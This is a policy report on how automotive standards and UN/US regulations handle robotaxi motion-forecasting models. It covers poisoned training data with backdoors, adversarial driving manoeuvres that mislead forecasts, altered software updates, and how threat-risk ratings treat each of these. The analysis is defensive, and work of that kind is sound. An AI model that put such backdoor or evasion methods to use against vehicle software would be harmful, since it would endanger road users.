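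An engineer can test a malicious driver's behaviour under ISO 21448, since a car that creeps and stops is the same triggering condition whatever its driver intends. The standard should therefore cover tricks that resemble ordinary driving. It is much less help with a sequence of movements that almost nobody would make by accident, because a developer who ranks scenarios by how often they occur in traffic would have little reason to look for one.

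Poisoned data is harder to assign to a standard. A model trained on it performs badly in certain situations, which resembles a functional insufficiency. But the cause is an attack, so the problem falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering.

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 neither includes nor excludes poisoning. It covers inadequate output from AI elements, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The document's table of related publications on AI safety contains no cybersecurity standard. One requirement could still apply. Hawkins reports that developers must provide evidence of "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", and a backdoor is unintended functionality. But the test methods he lists for AI components are analysing requirements, sampling from groups of similar inputs, checking values at the limits, and guessing likely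 errors. These would probably miss a backdoor unless a tester happened to guess its trigger.

Data integrity checks can also miss this kind of attack. They can show that nobody has altered a recording since it was made, but if an attacker drove past the company's test cars in a misleading way, the recordings would be genuine and pass every check.

ISO could have included more on adversarial inputs in ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a report for all industries on which ISO/PAS 8800 draws, has a clause on resilience to adversarial and malicious inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause with an equivalent title. ISO/TS 5083 may partly fill the gap, because its draft AI annex was titled "Safety and cybersecurity for AI" (Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*). However, a title is weak evidence of what the annex requires, and this one dates from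 two years before publication.

Specialists generally regard data poisoning and adversarial examples as security threats. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) discusses them separately from ISO/PAS 8800 and describes the standards for AI security as still at an early stage. One of these, the draft European standard *prEN 18282*, names both threats but is not specific to vehicles.

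*AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem* (Wallace Ruiz, 2026), a presentation from the testing company DEKRA, proposes a more concrete requirement. It would extend SESIP, a security certification scheme for connected devices, to AI components. Testers would choose a type of manipulation and a limit on its size, and manipulation within that limit must not raise the prediction error above a set threshold. For the waiting car, the rule might be that moving it by up to half a metre must not raise the forecast chance of it pulling out by more than 10 percentage points. Testers at the scheme's lower levels would use random changes and public tools, and those at the next level would use the best attacks known for that kind of system. Wallace Ruiz also lists what the scheme still lacks, including a catalogue of attack methods for AI and requirements for adversarial testing.

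### Who checks that a company conforms

All five standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. For example, a manufacturer can require a supplier's parts to meet ISO 26262. ISO writes standards but does not certify companies, so developers assess themselves or pay an outside assessor. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment, but the assessor can work for the developer if sufficiently independent of the project.

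A company's statement that it follows a standard is therefore only as reliable as the assessment behind it. It would be more useful to know who assessed the forecasting model, which version they examined and what they found. The standards can also change. In February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, just over a year after publishing it, according to ISO's entry in the Serbian standards catalogue.

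### Whether a process standard proves anything

Critics can point out that such standards mainly regulate how a company works, not how well its car must drive. Suppose one company accepts a needless emergency stop in every 1,000 encounters with waiting cars, and another accepts one in every 100,000. Both could analyse the hazard, justify their targets, test against them and keep excellent records. If each fleet met 10,000 waiting cars a day, the first would make ten needless stops a day and the second one every ten days. An outsider who knew only that both companies conformed could not tell which had the stricter target.

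Werling and colleagues share part of this concern, writing that existing standards alone are not enough to validate self-driving cars. With a driver supervising, a lane-keeping system that fails once in 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a company could demonstrate that rate in road tests. Without a supervising driver, the acceptable rate is far lower and much harder to demonstrate.

The main argument against a fixed test is that none could cover open roads. ISO/PAS 8800 argues that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers could also tune their models to a fixed test. If a regulator required cars to handle 500 driveway encounters, a model might pass all of them and still fail when a hedge hid half of the car waiting in the driveway. A limit on average displacement error would be worse,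 because a model can meet it while making the rare errors that cause crashes.

This is a good argument against relying on a fixed test alone, but it does not justify leaving out numerical limits. A company can set its own limits before testing and disclose them with the results. A regulator can keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly. A limit can also be relative. Waymo, for example, compares its software with an attentive driver, so the limit adjusts to the difficulty of each scenario.

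Producing the numbers is feasible for some components. Werling and colleagues give the example of three sensors that trigger braking if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

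p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000. Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so examining the sensors separately reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

The saving depends on failures being independent, which forecasting can undermine. All three sensors may record the waiting car correctly and pass the same history to one overconfident model. If that model is confidently wrong once in 5,000 encounters, adding a fourth sensor will not help. The company would need either a second forecasting method that fails in different situations or direct evidence about the first one. The calculation is even less reliable against an attacker, who can look for a movement that misleads both methods.

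## What cybersecurity approval of vehicles examines

In the European Union and many other markets, a manufacturer must show that it has protected a vehicle model against cyberattacks before an official authority grants type approval, the permission to sell that model. United Nations Regulation 155 sets the conditions for cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 sets those for software updates. Manufacturers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for the risk analysis that Regulation 155 requires.

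These rules directly cover attackers who alter the forecasting software or send a car false messages. They are much less clear about a driver who misleads this software simply by how they drive. Whether anyone tests for that depends largely on how the manufacturer rates the risk.

### The company audit and the vehicle approval

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2025) requires an authority to examine both the manufacturer and the vehicle. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, has separate procedures for auditing manufacturers and for testing vehicle types.

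The company audit covers the cyber security management system, which is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find, rate, reduce and test risks. These processes must apply during development, production and the years after production, until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, keep its risk assessment up to date, respond to new threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The certificate for the management system lasts up to three years.

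For each vehicle type, the manufacturer identifies the critical parts, assesses the risks to them, adds protection and tests whether it works. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, either alone or together with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample of the protective measures, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer rates an attack on the motion forecast as low risk, the authority may therefore never test the protection against it.

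The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat or tested too little. But the regulation sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database. The authorities keep manufacturers' proprietary information confidential. Approval is therefore decent evidence that a competent outsider reviewed the manufacturer's security work, but the public cannot tell whether that work included the forecasting model.

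The approval system also has practical weaknesses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. In May 2026, five countries proposed that the same authority should do both. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Germany asked what happens to a manufacturer's continuing duties if it goes out of business. If that happened, cars could be left on the road with nobody watching for new attacks on their software.

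### Which listed threats reach the forecast

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, along with protective measures. Several of them could produce a wrong forecast:

| Threat in Annex 5 | Possible effect on the forecast | Listed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed radio messages or satellite signals | A false vehicle appears, or the car mistakes its own position on the map | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered |
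| A Sybil attack, in which one sender imitates many vehicles | The model forecasts traffic that does not exist | Secure storage of cryptographic keys |
| Changes to data or code held in the vehicle | The car uses an altered map or forecasting model | Access control |
| Software altered before the update process begins | Every updated car receives the altered model | Secure update procedures |
| Staff who abuse their access to company servers | An altered map or model reaches the fleet | Controls against insider attacks |
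| Compromised parts or supplies | A supplier's model contains a backdoor | Good practice in development |
| Interference with sensors | Objects appear, vanish or move wrongly | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Replaced sensors or manipulated readings | The object history is false | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Some of these threats matter more for some cars than for others. A false radio message cannot add a vehicle to the forecast if the car tracks other vehicles only with its own cameras, radar and lidar. A false satellite position might still mislead such a car, unless it also locates itself by comparing its sensor data with its map.

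Regulation 155's protection against a compromised supplier is fairly general. It requires the manufacturer to identify and manage risks from suppliers and to follow good development practice. A manufacturer that buys a forecasting model could ask who trained it and on what data, then search it for a backdoor, but the regulation does not specify any of these steps.

Annex 5 includes ways to falsify a sensor's reading without entering a computer, such as using a magnet to disturb a sensor on the gearbox. Shining a laser at a lidar would probably also count as interference with a sensor. Annex 5 has no entry for a genuine scene that misleads the forecast, such as a driver weaving in the next lane to make a robotaxi brake. It also doesn't mention machine learning or training data.

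The protective measures that Annex 5 suggests have the same focus. One is to compare different sources of information to catch manipulated sensor data. This should help against a laser that creates a false object in the lidar data, because the cameras and radar will not detect the object, but it will not help against the weaving driver, because the car is real and the sensors will agree about it.

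The manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk", which could reasonably include the weaving driver. Regulation 155 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a model that an easy manoeuvre can mislead has such a weakness. The main counterargument is that the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a car moving about in its own lane is not obviously a cyber threat. A manufacturer could probably defend leaving the weaving driver out, because the authority would have to argue that an unlisted risk was relevant.

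Countries can close such gaps by extending the list. In April 2026 the UK proposed adding risks from companies that operate automated vehicles made by someone else. A hacker who broke into an operator's computers could send unauthorised requests to its cars. Regulation 155 covers risks from suppliers, but the UK pointed out that an operator is the manufacturer's customer rather than its supplier. A similar amendment could add deliberate deception of driving software.

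### What Regulation 156 establishes about a new model

Self-driving companies often replace their forecasting models, so approving the original vehicle is not enough. UN Regulation 156 covers later software updates. Its original version is available in Spanish in the EU's Official Journal as UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021).

The regulation defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. This definition should cover a forecasting model's learned parameters, and probably any map stored with the model. It does not cover the training data, which stays on the company's computers.

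The manufacturer must protect each update from manipulation before and during delivery. It must also keep a register of the software relevant to type approval, with the versions before and after each update and data for checking integrity, such as hash values. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a robotaxi brakes for no apparent reason, an investigator can calculate the hash of its forecasting model and compare it with the one in the register. A match is very strong evidence that the car had the model the company released.

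A matching hash is not evidence that the model was sound when the company released it. If an attacker poisons the training data and the company unknowingly trains a model with a backdoor, the company will calculate the hash from that model and send the model to its cars. Every integrity check will pass because nobody altered the file after its release. To trace the attack, the company would need records of its training data that show where each recording came from, who changed it and which models used it.

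An authentic update can also contain an ordinary mistake. Waymo's August 2025 release made some cars drive past stopped school buses. An integrity check would have passed that release because the fault was in the software Waymo meant to install.

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to confirm that each update has passed verification and validation, and to consider whether earlier test results still apply to the changed vehicle. The second duty matters for a new forecasting model, which can respond differently to scenes that the old one handled well. The regulation does not specify which scenes to test or how many errors to allow.

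According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, countries adopted a new series of amendments in November 2025 that revises the rules for the identification numbers linking a vehicle's software to its approvals. Better numbering will help investigators identify which software version a car was running, but it will not show how the company trained the model.

### The threat analysis, step by step

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434. That standard sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

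The following example is illustrative. The ratings are plausible guesses, not any manufacturer's figures.

1. **Asset:** The analyst chooses something worth protecting and the property that matters. Here it is the integrity of the forecast.
2. **Damage scenario:** The analyst describes the harm. A robotaxi on a fast road brakes hard for a cut-in that never comes, and a van hits it from behind.
3. **Threat scenario:** The analyst describes what could compromise the asset. Someone might replace the forecasting model through a software update, or might drive nearby in a way that misleads it.
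4. **Attack path:** The analyst works out the actions each attacker would take. An outsider could break into the update servers and steal the key that proves an update is genuine. An employee with access to releases could swap the model. A deceptive driver could search for a misleading manoeuvre or copy one that somebody else has published.
5. **Feasibility:** The analyst rates each path as high, medium, low or very low, according to how easy it is.
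6. **Impact:** The analyst rates the harm from negligible to severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. In this example the safety impact is major, one level below severe.
7. **Risk:** The analyst combines feasibility and impact into a value from 1 to 5.

The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that analysts can identify attack paths by starting with a threat and working out how someone might carry it out, or by starting with a known weakness and working out what it allows. Published attacks on forecasting models are a natural starting point for the second approach.

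However, an analyst could exclude the deceptive driver early if "integrity" means that nobody has altered the data or the software, because the driver alters neither. An analyst who wants to include this attack would do better to define the asset as the car's ability to brake only when it should. The driver's manoeuvres otherwise fit the procedure well, since *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes an attack path as a set of deliberate actions and does not require the attacker to gain access to a computer.

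### Rating an altered update and a deceptive driver

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the points for the most detailed one, in which the analyst scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack, so a total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For an attack with major impact, the risk value rises from 1 at very low feasibility to 4 at high feasibility.

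| Illustrative attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters an update | 17 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 40 | Very low | 1 |
| An employee alters an update | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 | Low | 2 |
| A driver finds a misleading manoeuvre | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 2 |
| A driver copies a published manoeuvre | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 4 |

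When several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of rating the threat by the most feasible path. The altered update therefore gets a risk value of 2, because the path through the employee is the most feasible. The deceptive driver also gets 2 while the manoeuvre is unknown, but 4 once somebody publishes one that works on this car.

The rating depends heavily on the estimate of how long it takes to find the manoeuvre. The table uses an estimate of up to six months, which scores 17 points. An estimate of up to one month would score 4, reducing the total from 24 to 11. That would raise feasibility from low to high and the risk from 2 to 4, even if no one had published anything. A manufacturer could hardly know which estimate is right without trying to find such a manoeuvre itself.

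Breier and Hou found the same instability in feasibility ratings for attacks on vehicle hardware. They rated four kinds of attack under different assumptions about what was already known and who was attacking. One, which uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a computer while it checks its software, received each of the four possible ratings, depending on the assumptions. They also cite earlier work by Schröder and Breier on machine learning in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

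A simpler method in the standard rates attacks only by the kind of access the attacker needs. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The altered update would then rate high, with a risk value of 4, however well the company protects its keys. The deceptive driver fits none of these categories. An analyst who chose "physical", because the attack takes place on the road, would have to rate it very low, with a risk value of 1, which would reverse the order in the table.

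The third method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general way of scoring software weaknesses. It calculates exploitability as

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V depends on the kind of access, C on the attack's complexity, P on the privileges the attacker needs, and U on whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20. Even with the easiest values for everything else,

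E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91.

Scores up to 1.05 are rated very low, so an attack classed as physical can never be rated higher than that. This makes little sense for the deceptive driver, who needs no contact with the robotaxi and has access to it whenever it is in traffic.

The choice of method could therefore determine what an authority tests. A manufacturer that used the points might rate a published manoeuvre as its most serious risk, while one that looked only at access might rate it as its least serious, and both could say they had followed an example in the standard. The points are better for forecasting because they can at least reflect how hard the attack is, but the analyst should show how the result changes with the time estimate.

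Breier and Hou suggest a useful rule for hardware, which is to give no credit for resistance to an attack without evidence of it. If the rule were applied to forecasting, a company could not assume that finding a misleading manoeuvre takes six months. It would have to rate the attack as if the method were already known, or have skilled testers search for such a manoeuvre and report how long it took.

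The two threats also need different protection. A company can require a valid digital signature on every update, and a tester can check this by trying to install an altered one. There is no equivalent safeguard against deceptive driving, so the company would have to make the forecasts harder to manipulate or make the planner respond more gently when the forecasts are uncertain. Testers would then have to measure how often a determined driver still succeeds.

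Altering an update is harder than driving deceptively, but it could affect thousands of cars at once, which is a good reason to give it priority. A deceptive driver affects only the cars nearby, unless others copy the method. The driver may be harder to catch, though, because a recording of a weaving car may look like careless driving, while an altered model can be identified by its wrong hash. Regulation 155 requires vehicles to provide data for analysing attempted attacks. For deceptive driving, the useful data would be the object histories and forecasts, ideally from many cars, so that investigators could see whether the same vehicle kept causing hard braking.

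### Official guidance on attacks against machine learning

Public agencies have described these attacks more directly than the regulations do. In 2021, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a report on AI in autonomous driving with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It treats misleading inputs and poisoned training data as threats, and recommends assessing the security of AI components throughout their life. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to consider manipulated sensor signals, such as altered road signs and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning.

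In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion. In evasion, an attacker shapes the input to a trained model, as the weaving driver does. The taxonomy applies to AI in general and does not set tests for vehicles.

None of this guidance binds manufacturers, but it could have some effect through Regulation 155. An authority could cite it as evidence that attacks on machine learning are a "relevant risk" that the manufacturer should have assessed. That argument is stronger for altered signs and poisoned data, which the agencies mention, than for deceptive driving.

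### Where the regulations apply

Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne.

Many other countries recognise approvals under the two regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* listed 61 participating countries and other parties in April 2026. Participants accept approvals that other members grant, but domestic law determines whether every new vehicle must have approval.

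Manufacturers need this approval to sell vehicles in the EU, but not to sell or operate them in the United States. A US robotaxi company can do a similar threat analysis voluntarily, as Waymo does under its cybersecurity criterion, but no US authority has to review the ratings before the cars go into service.

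## The 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles, and how the United States differs

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules require a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and an assessor judges the argument. The rules set few numerical limits, so what an assessor learns about motion forecasting depends largely on what the manufacturer submits. The United States voted for the rules, but its manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and its regulator deals with most faults after they appear on the road.

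### Two legal instruments

WP.29 adopted two versions of the rules because it works under two treaties. UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes countries such as the United States, where no authority approves vehicles before sale.

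Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 1958 treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. A member can also accept the regulation but tell the UN that it will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an effective date about a month after the vote, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

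GTR 26 became official with the vote, but it binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 treaty should begin a process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

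### What a manufacturer has to show

In Las Vegas, Zoox's forecasting model was too confident that cars waiting in driveways would pull out. A manufacturer seeking approval for a robotaxi with this problem would have several duties that might reveal the fault.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company-wide processes that covers development, production and the vehicles' years on the road, with regular internal and independent audits. An auditor could usefully check that the company has a procedure for finding forecasting faults and a person responsible for it, but could do so without examining any forecasts.

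In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the conditions in which the robotaxi will drive, including road types, speed limits, weather and other traffic. It then identifies hazards and presents evidence that it has dealt with them. If the robotaxi will use 45 mph roads with driveways, the assessor can ask how the vehicle responds to cars waiting there.

The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits. For the driveway fault, an assessor could ask the manufacturer to compare how often simulated and recorded drivers hesitate.

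After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must also store data about how the ADS performed. Sidley does not specify whether these data include forecasts and object histories.

The driving requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to reduce its severity. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, an ADS must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

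### What an assessor learns about the forecast

The rules do not mandate any particular technology, so an ADS need not produce a forecast that an assessor could inspect. If the manufacturer's argument relies on accurate forecasts, the assessor can ask for evidence of their accuracy. If the argument relies only on how the vehicle drives, the assessor may learn little about the forecasting model except that it exists.

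The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor would choose these tests by considering the system description and the claims in the safety case, and could test the vehicle within its intended conditions, at their limits or outside them. An assessor who suspected a problem with driveways could have a car creep forward and stop, to see whether the robotaxi braked dangerously. The assessor would also need the logs to check whether the forecast was right.

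A few staged tests cannot establish that a fault is rare. If the robotaxi passes 20 driveway tests, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 14% of such encounters. A robotaxi that fails once in 5,000 encounters has a 99.6% chance of passing all 20. Confirmatory tests are therefore much better for checking a suspected weakness than for estimating how often forecasts go wrong.

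End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, are harder to assess. Japan raised concerns about them in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these included limited insight into how the model decides, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding a crash's root cause. Japan proposed that regulators identify the problems, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

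Scrutiny of the forecasting model during approval could also become less direct if a supplier makes the ADS. The UK has begun to consider whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the vehicles that use it, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle type. But the UK warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A vehicle manufacturer might then have to rely on a forecasting model that it could not examine.

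### Deceptive drivers, training data and cybersecurity

An annex to Regulation 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that experts replied that the annex already described animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether an ADS would have to respond to insects.

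As with ISO 21448, such a list can cover deliberate tricks that resemble ordinary behaviour. But the European Commission's proposed guidance calls only for a broad range of real-world behaviour relevant to where the ADS will drive, so a manufacturer could meet it without searching for more unusual behaviour.

In the earlier example, a weaving driver makes a robotaxi brake so hard that a van hits it from behind. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the robotaxi's needless braking caused the collision, which the rules forbid. The manufacturer could blame the weaving driver or argue that the van was following too closely. Guidance proposed by SAE, an engineering standards body, would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during approval testing. If the ADS had played a part, the manufacturer would have to show that it had fixed the problem. The guidance would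 help if the weaving trick happened to cause a collision during a test, but it would not require anyone to try the trick.

SAE's proposed guidance on reports after deployment could also delay a response, because a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supported that conclusion. A trick that had worked twice might seem too rare to qualify, even if anyone could copy it.

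The published summaries of the rules do not mention deliberately deceptive driving or poisoned training data, but they are short, so this is weak evidence that the full texts omit them. Two other developments are better evidence that regulators see a gap in the treatment of training data. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. WP.29's group on AI is also drafting a reference document that treats data as relevant to safety.

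The Dutch proposal could lead companies to keep better records of where their training data came from. However, it would regulate a company's processes instead of setting technical requirements, and it is meant to avoid requiring AI tests for individual products or new approval for each updated model. An auditor might find the records in order even if the model contained a backdoor.

The Netherlands presented its AI system as an addition to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. This suggests that Regulations 155 and 156 would remain the main rules on protection against hacking, although the new rules require protection for stored driving data. A country that adopted GTR 26 without comparable cybersecurity rules could therefore have a detailed safety case for the ADS but no required check on who could alter its forecasting model.

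### How the United States deals with faults

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). None of these standards covers how well an ADS drives, so no federal official has to review a forecasting model before it goes into service. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports and its powers over safety defects.

Companies report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists 106 companies that must comply. They have to report a crash on a public road if the ADS was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds, and if the crash meets certain criteria:

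- **Within five days:** someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- **By the 15th of the following month:** a less serious crash damaged property, and the damage probably exceeded $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS vehicle hit another vehicle or object.

The company would have to report the incident if the van hit the robotaxi hard enough to cause $2,000 of damage, but not if the van stopped in time, even if the weaving driver had fooled ten robotaxis that day. The order is therefore a poor way to find a forecasting weakness before someone crashes.

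A crash report includes the vehicle's movement before the crash and a written account, but a company could complete both without describing the forecast. NHTSA can then legally require the company to answer specific questions, and could ask for object histories and forecasts.

NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), its discussions with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Some of those investigations and recalls may have involved driver-assistance systems, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order also covers. They are good evidence that reports can lead to action, but they do not show how many faults NHTSA missed.

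Under US law, a company must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. For software, this usually means an update. A company can issue a recall on its own initiative or under pressure, as Cruise did in 2024 over unexpected braking. If NHTSA doubts that a recall covered enough vehicles or fixed the problem, it can open a recall query, as it did in November 2026 over Waymo's school bus update.

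Defect law could probably apply to a forecasting weakness that only an attacker would exploit. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after researchers showed that they could take control of a Jeep remotely. NHTSA might have more trouble proving that a forecasting model's vulnerability to being misled by an unusual manoeuvre is a defect, since human drivers also misread one another.

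The two systems differ most before deployment:

| | Countries that apply Regulation 185 | United States, federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An authority examines the safety case and can run tests | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and no standard covers how well an ADS drives |
| Information about forecasts | Mainly what the manufacturer uses in its safety case | Mainly what NHTSA requests in an investigation |
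| After deployment | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety-relevant events | Named companies report crashes that meet set criteria |

NHTSA does have some control in advance over vehicles that do not meet the existing standards, such as those without a steering wheel, because manufacturers need an exemption to deploy them commercially. Since June 2025, NHTSA has been able to attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them later. For example, it could keep a vehicle off fast roads until the manufacturer had dealt with a forecasting fault. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car that meets the standards needs no exemption, even if it uses the same forecasting model.

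### Federal and Californian rules in December 2026

The United States may eventually have a standard for how an ADS drives, because NHTSA began work on performance requirements on 10 March 2026. By law, a federal standard must be practicable and use objective terms, and its test procedures must let a manufacturer determine whether a vehicle complies. A requirement to drive like a "competent and careful" person would be difficult to fit within these limits, so NHTSA may have to write fixed tests instead.

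Most of the other federal changes would remove obstacles. NHTSA has proposed amending standards for gear displays, windscreen wipers, tyre labels and brakes to suit vehicles without manual controls. If such changes let more of these vehicles comply, fewer manufacturers will need exemptions, and NHTSA will have fewer chances to impose conditions. NHTSA is also drafting a rule to make the crash reporting requirements permanent.

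NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, testing and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. None of the listed chapters is specifically about cybersecurity or training data, although NHTSA already has separate cybersecurity guidance. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace varying state rules with a federal framework.

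For now, state rules matter a great deal. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and a company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit without waiting for a federal recall. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways since November 2026. These powers let California act quickly once it knows about a problem, but they do not by themselves show how thoroughly anyone examined the forecasts beforehand.

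### Flexible rules and the assessor's judgement

Supporters of the UN approach argue that rules should not dictate how an ADS works. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, praises rules that focus on outcomes and apply to any technology in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group contributed to the regulation, emphasises the safety case and continuous learning from deployed vehicles in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

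A good argument for flexible rules is that driving software can change much faster than regulations. The GTR took about ten years to finalise, and Regulation 185 needs a six-month objection period. Zoox changed its forecasting software and updated its fleet within nine days of the Las Vegas crash. A numerical limit in a treaty regulation could be out of date long before countries agreed to change it, but an assessor can demand new evidence as soon as a new kind of failure appears.

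The disadvantage is that two assessors can reach different decisions on the same vehicle. Suppose an ADS has 2.5 crashes per million miles. One manufacturer counts any sober driver as competent and careful, and calculates a human rate of 3. Another also excludes drivers who are distracted or speeding, and calculates a rate of 2. The ADS would pass the first comparison and fail the second. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes guidance under which manufacturers should explain their method, but no approach is presumed better.

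A lenient decision can also affect every country that accepts the approval. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Switzerland asks whether authorities that accept an approval must meet the regulation's competence requirements, and the UK replies that only the authority granting it must. A country could therefore admit a vehicle without having anyone qualified to question its safety case, although it makes sense not to repeat every assessment.

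The text also has gaps that flexibility does not justify. In October 2026, the UK reported that Regulation 185 lacked assessment instructions for some requirements and included others that matched no requirement. WP.29's working group has set up a workshop where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. Official guidance may not arrive until after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

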